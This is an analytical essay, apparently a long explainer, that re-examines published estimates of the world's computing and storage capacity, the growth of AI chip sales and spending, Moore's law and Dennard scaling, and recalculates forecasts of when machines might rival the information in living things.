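Computers would have made up 40% to 4,000% of world wealth, so at least one input had to be wrong.

Grace considered three explanations and judged that the estimate of capacity was the source of the problem. Another possibility was that most computing sat in large projects that had bought hardware unusually cheaply. That seemed unlikely, because the price data already included supercomputers, and Titan, a supercomputer built from ordinary processors and graphics chips, cost no less per operation than its parts. The wealth figure might also have been wrong, but comparing the yearly cost of computing with yearly world output gave a similarly absurd result. AI Impacts calculated that the capacity in Naik's range would cost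 13% to 1,300% of gross world product each year.

AI Impacts also made its own estimate from spending. The world spent roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015, which would have bought 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s if all of it went on the cheapest hardware. Assuming that hardware lasts three years, the stock was three times as large, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Purchases in earlier years were probably smaller and many buyers pay more than the lowest price, so AI Impacts allowed for a stock up to four times smaller. This lowered the bottom of the range to 7.5 × 10^19, below Hilbert and López's total for 2007. Since the world's computing capacity had surely not shrunk, AI Impacts raised the bottom and settled on 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, worth 0.3 to 1.9% of world output.

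This solved one puzzle but created another, because capacity that low would have grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, after two decades of growth at about 80% a year. AI Impacts had no firm explanation, but suggested that hardware prices might have been falling more slowly or that people might have cut their spending.

The page now opens with a warning that it is out of date and "may have been inaccurate in 2015". The most suspicious input is the price. AI Impacts used $5 for a billion instructions per second in 2007, so a price of $3 in 2015 means that computing became only 40% cheaper in eight years. A reader commented that a 2017 Xbox performs 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At $3 per billion, it would have cost $18,000, but it sold for about $500.

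If the right price was 30 times lower, the spending in AI Impacts' calculation would have bought a stock of 10^22 to 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which overlaps the bottom of the extrapolated range. Growth since 2007 would be 63% to 97% a year, so the unexplained slowdown would disappear too. The lower price may overstate the stock, since much hardware spending goes on screens, memory and other parts that add no operations. Part of the discrepancy may be a difference in units. Supercomputer speeds usually refer to arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, while a console's speed refers to arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which needs much less circuitry.

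Grace's test is still a good one, even though its main conclusion may have been wrong. Extending a growth rate takes one line of arithmetic, and multiplying the result by a price takes one more. The price check can reveal an inconsistency, but not which number to change.

### Counting AI chips

Epoch AI's current estimates also divide spending by price, but for one kind of hardware and one chip model at a time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia, the largest seller. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, based on the company's statements to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. It has less data on other makers. It estimates the number of Google's chips from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and takes Huawei's volumes from analysts. Its estimates for Amazon's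 chips are the least certain.

Epoch AI's model can be checked against sales figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since announced. He said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China in both cases. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. An error of 15 or 20% is about a quarter of a doubling, far too small to matter in a crossover date.

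The estimate also passes Grace's test. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between early 2022 and October 2025 was about $264 billion, well under 1% of one year's world output.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold so far were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, and servers, cooling and other equipment would roughly double that. Four months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were in operation if chips take three months to go from delivery to use, or about 12 million if they take six.

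Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but for now this makes little difference to its total. Its quarterly figures, added up from the start of 2022, give about 0.3 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2022, 1.6 million by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had already been retired, subtracting them would lower the total at the end of 2025 by only 8%.

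### How fast the number of AI chips is growing

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales and estimates that computing capacity doubles every seven months. This is 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. Capacity grows faster than the chips improve, mainly because companies are buying more chips.

The slope depends on how the analyst handles gaps in the data. Fitting the same kind of line to the complete quarters in Epoch AI's table, from April 2022 to September 2025, gives growth of 3.9-fold a year. Including the last quarter of 2025, for which many sales figures were still missing, lowers the estimate to 3.4-fold.

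Another gap is that figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so adding them to the data looks like growth. Epoch AI considers this effect minimal, saying these makers had less than 10% of production in early 2024, but its own table has them supplying a quarter of the capacity sold in that period. Excluding them from the fit to complete quarters reduces the growth from 3.9-fold to 3.6-fold. All these results lie within the published interval, so the gaps don't overturn the estimate, but they could shift it by a good part of its stated uncertainty.

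Sales and stock can also grow at different rates. If sales grow by a constant percentage for long enough, the stock grows by the same percentage, but when sales growth slows, the stock's growth takes time to slow too. By Epoch AI's figures, the stock grew more than fivefold in 2023, about fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the stock's growth should be approaching that rate.

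The 2.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 fits this. If the stock grows that much during 2026, it will end the year at about 50 million H100-equivalents. Growth is less steady from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google chips doubled from 1 million H100-equivalents in the second quarter of 2026 to 2 million in the third, partly because of a switch to a more powerful model.

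Epoch AI also tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, which gives a separate, though so far incomplete, check on these sales-based totals. Its *AI data centers* estimates that by September 2026 the 86 sites in its database held 44% of the world's AI computing.

### What the chip count leaves out

Epoch AI counts only chips designed for AI and sold since 2022. It leaves out phones, PCs, game consoles, gaming graphics cards, the chips in self-driving cars, ordinary server processors, and anything sold before 2022. In 2007, PCs and consoles alone made up 91% of general-purpose computing capacity.

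The reader's comment on the AI Impacts page gives figures for a rough estimate of what is missing. It assumes about 4 billion personal computers in 2021 and quotes 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a laptop. The comment's own answer is a thousand times too low because it multiplies by 3 × 10^9 instead of 3 × 10^12. At 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s each, those computers could perform 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This total is probably too high, because many cheap laptops and phones have much weaker graphics chips.

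An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 20 million H100-equivalents perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Personal devices may therefore have had more than a third of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 and most of it at the end of 2023.

This affects the growth rate much more than the total. Suppose, for simplicity, that personal devices stayed at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s throughout.

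| End of year | AI chips (FLOP/s) | AI chips and personal devices (FLOP/s) | Growth in the combined total during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^22 | – |
| 2024 | 7 × 10^21 | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.4-fold |
| 2025 | 2 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 1.7-fold |
| 2026 (at 2.6-fold growth in AI chips) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 2-fold |

AI chips supplied all the growth in the combined total in 2024 and 2025, but the total still grew much more slowly than they did. By the end of 2026 they make up about 80% of the total, so it should grow nearly as fast as they do from then on. The share of application-specific chips rose in a similar way between 1986 and 2007, from 60% of the total to 97%. Applying the growth rate of AI chips to all computers was a serious mistake for 2023 but is a much smaller one now.

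### Numerical precision

Computers can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number, while AI models work well with 16 or 8. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 10^15 on 16-bit numbers and 2 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers. The chip is therefore about 30 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers.

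Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit rates because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's companion database, *AI Chip Users* (2026), uses the 16-bit rate instead. Choosing 8-bit over 16-bit rates barely changes the number of H100-equivalents, since halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed of every chip, including the H100. But it roughly doubles the total when that number is converted into operations per second.

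The table converts the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 into several units. The last column is calculated assuming a two-year doubling time and no change in life's total.

| What counts as one operation | Operations per second | Shift in crossover date |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP | 2 × 10^22 | – |
| 8-bit operation | 4 × 10^22 | 2 years earlier |
| 64-bit FLOP, at the H100's rate | 1.3 × 10^21 | 8 years later |
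| Bit operation, 100 for each 16-bit FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 13 years earlier |
| Bit operation, 100 for each 8-bit operation | 4 × 10^24 | 15 years earlier |
| Transistor switch, 480 to 48,000 for each 16-bit FLOP | 10^25 to 10^27 | 18 to 31 years earlier |

(The figures for transistors scale up Ho and colleagues' estimate for 4-bit arithmetic, on their assumption that circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits.)

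These shifts appear only when someone converts the machine total into a smaller unit but not the biological total, so they don't reflect a real change in the world. Laughlin avoids this by measuring both DNA copying and computing in bit operations, counting each FLOP as 100 bit operations.

The factor of 100 is about right for 16-bit numbers. In the simplest method of multiplication, the computer multiplies every significant bit of one number by every significant bit of the other. A standard 16-bit number has 11 significant bits, so multiplying two of them takes 121 one-bit products. Two 64-bit numbers, with 53 significant bits each, take 2,809, and two 8-bit whole numbers take 64. Multiplying these counts by the H100's speeds gives 1.2 × 10^17 one-bit products per second at 16 bits, 1.3 × 10^17 at 8 bits and 1.9 × 10^17 at 64 bits. If the conversion factor depends on the length of the numbers,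 the 30-fold difference between the chip's 8-bit and 64-bit speeds therefore shrinks to less than twofold. A fixed factor of 100 for every kind of FLOP leaves the 30-fold difference in place.

The unit can affect the growth rate as well. Running a large AI model depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and the peak rate measures neither. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that an index of useful capacity for running AI models rose 4.6-fold while peak 8-bit capacity rose 2.6-fold. At those rates, useful capacity doubles about every five and a half months and peak capacity about every nine. If the growth could continue, forty doublings would take 18 years for useful capacity and 29 for peak capacity.

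### The published totals compared

Each published estimate has its own date, coverage and unit.

| Estimate | Date | Coverage | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | All computers | 2 × 10^20 instructions |
| Naik | 2014 | All computers | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| AI Impacts | End of 2015 | All computers | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
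| Lloyd and Reilly | 2025 | All computers | 10^20 to 10^22 logical operations |
| Laughlin | Mid-2025 | All computers | 6 × 10^24 bit operations |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | AI chips sold since 2022 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP (16-bit) |
| Kurian | 2025 | All computers, deliberately too high | 10^28 operations |

Lloyd and Reilly's range is too low for the end of 2025. AI chips alone could then perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is twice the top of the range and 20 times the 10^21 FLOP/s that they treat as typical. Using this higher figure instead of 10^21 would make a crossover date nine years earlier if computing capacity doubles every two years.

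In *the singularity*, Laughlin assumed that all the world's computing, phones included, was equivalent to 30 million H100s in mid-2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 12.6 million by then, which leaves about 17 million for everything else. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, those 17 million would provide 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s, reasonably close to the rough figure for personal devices. But Laughlin credits each H100 with 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a rate the chip reaches only in calculations that let it skip zeros. Using the ordinary rate, which is half that, halves Laughlin's total to 3 × 10^24 bit operations per second.

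Kurian's 10^28 fails Grace's price test by a wide margin. Reaching it would take 10 trillion H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or more than a thousand per person. At $25,000 apiece, they would cost a thousand times the 2016 figure for the world's total wealth. Reading Kurian's operations as bit operations cuts the cost a hundredfold, to about ten times that wealth. The number is safe as an upper bound, but starting a forecast from it credits machines with 19 doublings they have not yet made, or 38 years of growth at the two-year doubling time he uses.

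## Moore's law and the sources of growth in computing

A crossover date depends more on the assumed doubling time than on the estimated total of computing by either machines or life. Many forecasters take the doubling time from Moore's law, which describes the number of components on a chip rather than the amount of computing in the world. That amount also grows when people buy more chips, and extra spending explains about two-thirds of the growth in AI chips since 2022.

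### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he made his first forecast. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained why the cost per component is lowest at a certain circuit size. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package more thinly. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect, so beyond that size the cost of each working component rises.

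In 1965, the cost per component was lowest for integrated circuits with 50 components. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the forecast on a line through five data points.

As of 1975, the number of components on a chip had continued to double every year. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided the growth since 1959 among three sources.

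| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Better use of the chip's area | 100 | 6.6 |
| **All three** | **about 65,000** | **16** |

Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines to keep getting finer. Better use of the chip's area had contributed most, but little unused area remained, and he thought it could supply at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980. Larger chips and finer lines had together supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years, so his forecast was slightly cautious.

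It was a good forecast. Koomey (2011) found that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. Extending the old yearly doubling from 1975 to 2006 would have given an answer about 14,000 times too high. The two-year rate has also lasted. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion, which works out at one doubling every two years. (The B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, so it stretches the meaning of "a chip".)

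### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles, or basic steps, it completes per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles per second, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips peaked at about 6.2 billion.

Clock speeds rose for so long because smaller transistors are faster and use less energy. Moore had noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could run faster at the same power per unit area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the full rule, which engineers call Dennard scaling. Suppose each new generation of chips halves a transistor's area, shrinking its length and width by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and that its voltage falls by the same factor.

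1. The transistor switches 1.4 times faster.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it needs per volt, falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by a factor of 1.4 × 2 = 2.8.
4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses 2.8/1.4 = 2 times less power.
5. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat as before.

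The rule stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns off when its voltage drops below a threshold, and lowering the supply voltage means lowering the threshold too. But some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off, and at room temperature the leakage rises tenfold for roughly every 60 millivolts the threshold is lowered.

With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 per generation. If the clock speed still rose by the same factor, each transistor would use as much power as before, and the heat from each square centimetre would double with every generation. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors, or cores, on each chip instead.

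Even at a constant clock speed, the heat per unit area rises by about 40% each generation. Designers therefore have to leave some transistors, known as dark silicon, switched off at any moment. New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) adds that many programs don't divide well among cores, so doubling the cores rarely doubles the speed. Counts of peak capacity leave this out, so a chip with 1,000 cores is counted as 1,000 times as fast as one core, whatever program it runs.

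### Five trends with different rates

Growth in energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, slowed at about the same time. Efficiency had doubled every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Electronic Design's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency* (2016) puts the gain by 2000 at more than ten-billion-fold. Koomey's reanalysis of the data, *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000 and attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling.

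The size of the slowdown makes sense. Under Dennard scaling, each generation improved efficiency 2.8-fold, or one and a half doublings. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors provides only half a doubling per generation, so at two years per generation efficiency would double every four years. Measured efficiency has doubled faster than that because designers found other savings.

Later studies give similar rates. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, found that the best efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved 1.34-fold a year since 2019, doubling every 2.4 years.

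The most recent evidence on energy efficiency is less encouraging. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the record for supercomputer efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, but finds no significant improvement in the latest rankings. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that further progress will require new devices and materials as well as better designs.

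People often call all of these trends "Moore's law", along with falling prices and the growth of computing in general. The table shows how much the trends differ. Its last column gives the time forty doublings, the number in the invented example at the start, would take at each trend's latest rate.

| What doubles | Earlier doubling time | Latest doubling time | Time for forty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
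| Components per chip | 1 year (1959–1975) | 2 years (1971–2024) | 80 years |
| Clock speed | 2.7 years (1971–2004) | 28 years (2004–2024) | over 1,000 years |
| Operations per joule | 1.6 years (1940s–2000) | 2.3 to 2.6 years (since 2000) | 92 to 104 years |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | – | 1.7 years (2023–2025) | about 70 years |
| Total computing capacity | 14 months (1986–2007, all computers) | 9 months (since 2024, new AI chips) | 30 years |

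Only the last row measures the quantity in the crossover formula. Kurian's two-year doubling time comes from the first row, and nobody has found that the world's total grew that slowly over a long period.

### How much of the growth is spending

The capacity that people buy in a year equals the money they spend multiplied by the performance each dollar buys. If spending grows by a factor m each year and performance per dollar by a factor p, the capacity bought grows by m × p. The total in use also depends on how many old machines people retire:

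total this year = total last year − retirements + spending × performance per dollar

If m, p and the working life of a machine stay constant, the total eventually grows by m × p as well. Retirements have made little difference to the recent growth in AI chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chip performance an average dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The seven-month doubling in capacity sold is growth of 3.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 1.49 gives 2.2, so spending must have more than doubled every year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth, or log(2.2)/log(3.3). Had spending stayed flat, the capacity sold would have doubled every 21 months.

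Epoch AI's spending and sales estimates show how the split changed from year to year.

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions of 2025 dollars) | Capacity sold (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth in spending | Growth in capacity sold | Share of growth from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 120 | 5.3 | 3.1-fold | 4.1-fold | 80% |
| 2025 | 196 | 13 | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 54% |

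Over the two years, spending grew fivefold and capacity sold grew tenfold, so spending supplied 70% of the growth. (The missing 2023 figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei exaggerate both growth rates in 2024.)

Better chips contributed much more in 2025 than in 2024 because performance per dollar improves in spurts. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Some of that jump comes from the choice of unit. Epoch AI's price index counts Nvidia's GB300 as nearly four H100s, compared with 2.5 in the table's H100-equivalents, because the index factors in the chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic. Using the index for both years lowers spending's share from 70% to 65%.

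The slower growth since 2024 splits more evenly. Purchases of capacity have grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and dividing by 1.49 leaves spending growth of about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* finds the same growth rate since early 2023 in capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which neared half a trillion dollars in 2025. That spending includes buildings and equipment for other purposes, so the match is only inexact evidence about chips, but the figure comes from the buyers' filings rather than the chip makers' sales.

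Capital spending was still rising quickly in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, slightly less than they had planned in July, because Microsoft's suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

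In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capital spending on AI would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending grows 70% a year while world output grows 5% in money terms, that share rises by a factor of 1.7/1.05, or about 1.6, every year.

| Share of world output spent on AI computing | Years from 2026 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 2026 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 2031 |
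| 25% (about what the world now invests in everything) | 6.7 | 2033 |
| 100% | 9.6 | 2036 |

The last row is impossible, and the row above it would mean building no houses, roads or factories. Spending can therefore keep growing at this pace for at most about seven years, unless the economy starts to grow much faster.

Companies may run short of money sooner. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings. Their revenue has grown more slowly than their investment. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* reports that revenue from the largest cloud companies' main digital services grew by an average of 18% a year over the two years to mid-2025, though revenue from some generative AI services was growing by more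 than 150%.

Analysts expect more investment. S&P Global (2026) cites forecasts that by 2028 the same five companies will account for 52% of capital spending by the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from 13% in 2020 and 30% in 2025. But investment can rise without growing 70% a year. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026) reports a forecast that four companies will spend $5.3 trillion by 2030, including up to $725 billion in 2026. If the total covers the five years from 2026, their spending would grow only about 19% a year. If performance per dollar still improved by 49% a year, the capacity sold would double about every 15 months.

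Once computing takes up a fixed share of the economy, spending on it can grow only as fast as the economy. World output grows about 3% a year after inflation. Multiplying 1.03 by 1.49 gives 1.53-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 19 months. Forty doublings at that rate take 65 years, compared with 30 years at the nine-month rate.

The share at which spending levels off has little effect on the wait. If spending rises from 1% to 10% of world output before it levels off, the tenfold increase supplies 3.3 of the forty doublings, and the wait falls from 65 years to 59. Most of the delay comes from losing the growth in spending, whenever that happens. So Kurian's two-year doubling time, though taken from the wrong quantity, is closer to a rate the economy could sustain than the seven- or nine-month figure is.

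AI could change this by speeding up the economy, which Epoch AI considers the only way for such rapid growth in computing to continue. If world output grew 30% a year and computing kept a constant share of it, capacity would double about once a year, and forty doublings would take about 42 years. But 30% is ten times the present growth rate, so forecasters should say when they assume it.

### Whether new technologies will keep arriving

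Even a 19-month doubling time requires performance per dollar to keep improving at that rate for decades, which chips like today's can't do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts current hardware at about 10^18 FLOP per year for each dollar of its price, and the maximum for this kind of chip at 10^23. The maximum comes from Ho and colleagues' energy limit, assuming electricity costs one cent per kilowatt-hour and hardware lasts ten years.

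The calculation appears to mix two units. The current figure describes 16-bit arithmetic, but the maximum uses the energy limit for 4-bit arithmetic, which is 16 times more favourable. Using the 16-bit limit throughout gives a maximum of about 10^22. The remaining improvement is therefore 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, or 13 to 17 doublings. That would take 23 to 28 years at one doubling every 1.7 years.

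Raising spending from 1% to 100% of world output would add at most another 6.6 doublings. At least 17 of the forty doublings would still have to come from a larger economy or a different technology.

Kurzweil expects a different technology to succeed integrated circuits. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that integrated circuits were the fifth technology of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each earlier technology improved quickly and then slowed, but by then engineers had developed the next. He also argues that progress speeds up, and estimates that computing per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

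The long record supports part of this. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. That is 41 to 46 doublings, so computing has already grown once by as much as the invented example requires, though it took several technologies. But Nordhaus also found that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War, so growth has not followed one steady curve since the nineteenth century.

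Kurzweil's claim of acceleration has not held up. The performance per dollar of AI chips now doubles every 1.7 years, not every year or less. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 from 2016. That is also a doubling every 1.7 years, so the pace has hardly changed in nine years.

Past replacements don't guarantee another, because each new technology was a separate invention that relied on physics its predecessor did not use. The success of vacuum tubes, for example, did not ensure that transistors would work. Five technologies also give only four replacements to learn from. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from a run of past ones, gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next replacement arrives and a 5 in 9 chance that the next four all do. These odds are too favorable to Kurzweil because the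 formula assumes that the replacements resemble one another, as repeated tosses of one coin do.

Other technologies stopped improving and had no successor. Airliners fly no faster today than in the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde was in service from 1976 to 2003. Clock speed is an example within computing, since nothing has replaced Dennard scaling in more than 20 years. Kurzweil could reply that clock speed was never his measure, and that computing per dollar kept improving because engineers found other methods, such as using many cores.

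That reply is fair, but some of the other methods can work only a few times. Shortening numbers is the clearest example. An H100 is about 30 times faster with 8-bit arithmetic than with 64-bit, and the newest chips gain again by using 4 bits. Only two more halvings are possible, because the second leaves a single bit. Moore described a similar situation in 1975, when the largest source of past growth was also the one closest to its limit.

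### Exponential growth and S-shaped growth

When growth has a ceiling, it usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly at first and levelling off later. The standard version is the logistic curve,

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where N is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which N reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K). When N is 1% of the ceiling, the curve grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential with the same r, so data from that period can't reveal the ceiling.

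The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and initially grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 98 | 98 | 89 |
| 8 | 1,526 | 1,524 | 604 |
| 10 | 9,537 | 9,447 | 905 |
| 15 | 931,000 | 482,000 | 999 |

After three years, these curves differ by at most about 1.5%. Epoch AI gives most of its sales estimates a margin of about 1.5-fold in either direction, so three years of such data would not be enough to distinguish the curves.

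The interval around a fitted growth rate also gives little warning of a ceiling. For the seven-month doubling, the interval ran from 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year, an error of about 17% in r. Logistic growth slows by 17% when the quantity reaches about a sixth of its ceiling, which leaves fewer than three doublings. A fit to several past years would show the slowdown even later, because it averages in the earlier, faster growth.

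An error in the doubling time changes the crossover date, but if computing levels off below life's total, the crossover never happens. Someone who projects forty doublings from three or four years of sales assumes that computing can grow to at least a trillion times its present total, and the sales data contain no evidence that it can.

The slowdown since 2023 could be the start of an S-shaped curve or the end of the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT appeared. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. This further slowing may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

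## The published crossover dates, recalculated

Three papers give a crossover date. Gillings and colleagues expect digital storage to match the biosphere's DNA in about 2124. Lingam and colleagues expect internet traffic to overtake the signals between microbes in 2113. Kurian compares all the operations that computers and life have ever performed and estimates that computers will catch up in about 160 years, or in 14 if quantum computers take over. Laughlin gives the size of the gap between life and machines but no date, so readers who want one have to supply a growth rate. Each calculation is short enough to repeat with one number changed.

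### Storage

Gillings and colleagues start from 5 × 10^21 bytes (5 zettabytes) of digital storage in 2014. A byte can hold four base pairs, so the 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA on Earth are equivalent to 1.325 × 10^37 bytes. That is 2.65 × 10^15 times the digital total, so digital storage would have to double about 51 times to match it. They put growth in digital storage at 30 to 38% a year and conclude that digital storage will rival DNA in about 110 years.

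With a yearly growth rate g in place of a doubling time, the crossover formula becomes

T = ln(2.65 × 10^15) / ln(1 + g)

and only the top of their range gives 110 years.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from 2014 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Top of the range | 110 | 2124 |
| 32% | Doubling every 2.5 years, the paper's figure for the previous three decades | 128 | 2142 |
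| 30% | Bottom of the range | 135 | 2149 |
| 23% | Hilbert and López's measurement for 1986 to 2007, including analogue media | 172 | 2186 |

Gillings and colleagues also write that digital information will overtake DNA "within a century", which would require digital information to grow by 43% a year. They write in their abstract that it "has reached a similar magnitude to information in the biosphere", but by their own figures it is still 15 orders of magnitude smaller.

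The published figures imply that digital storage has already overtaken humanity's genomes. The genomes of everyone alive, at one copy per person, would take up about 10^19 bytes. In 2014 the world stored 500 times as much digital data, which is about nine doublings. At 2.5 years per doubling, the crossing happened in about 1992.

Storage has since grown more slowly than any rate in the table. The market research company IDC tracks the world's installed storage by adding up the capacity installed over several years and subtracting devices that have failed or left service, according to I-Connect007's *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019). StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) gives IDC's total for 2020 as 6.8 zettabytes, and IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*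 gives 7.9 zettabytes for 2021, a rise of about 16%. At the rates that Gillings and colleagues assumed, their 5 zettabytes would have grown to between 31 and 48 by 2021.

IDC did not expect much faster growth in later years. One of its forecasts was 17.8% a year to 2024, and Digitalisation World's *Data storage crisis ahead?* reports another of 19.2%. By June 2025, in IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025), IDC research manager Adam Wright was describing the expansion of storage as marked by "uncertainty and restraint", even though the world was generating data faster and faster.

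If storage grows 17% a year from 7.9 zettabytes in 2021, it would match DNA in 2244, which is 120 years later than the published date. At 19.2% a year, it would match DNA in 2221.

The starting figure was probably wrong too, but that matters much less. Extrapolating IDC's series backwards at 17% a year gives 2.7 zettabytes for 2014, about half the figure Gillings and colleagues used. At 38% annual growth, storage doubles in about two years, so halving the starting figure delays the crossover by only about two years.

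Errors in the DNA total also shift the crossover date more when growth is slow. If life has a tenth of the DNA in the published estimate, which is possible if plants have fewer and larger cells, the crossover comes seven years earlier at 38% growth and 15 years earlier at 17%.

Forecasts of stored data are easy to confuse with forecasts of data created. IDC predicted in 2018 that the data created each year would grow from 33 zettabytes to 175 in 2025, or 27% a year. StorageNewsletter contrasts this with IDC's forecast that only 8.9 zettabytes would be in storage in 2024, because people keep very little of what they create. Using created data would move the crossover from 2244 to 2159, but it would compare a yearly flow with a stock. Much of the data created each year exists only briefly, while the DNA total counts what is physically present at one time.

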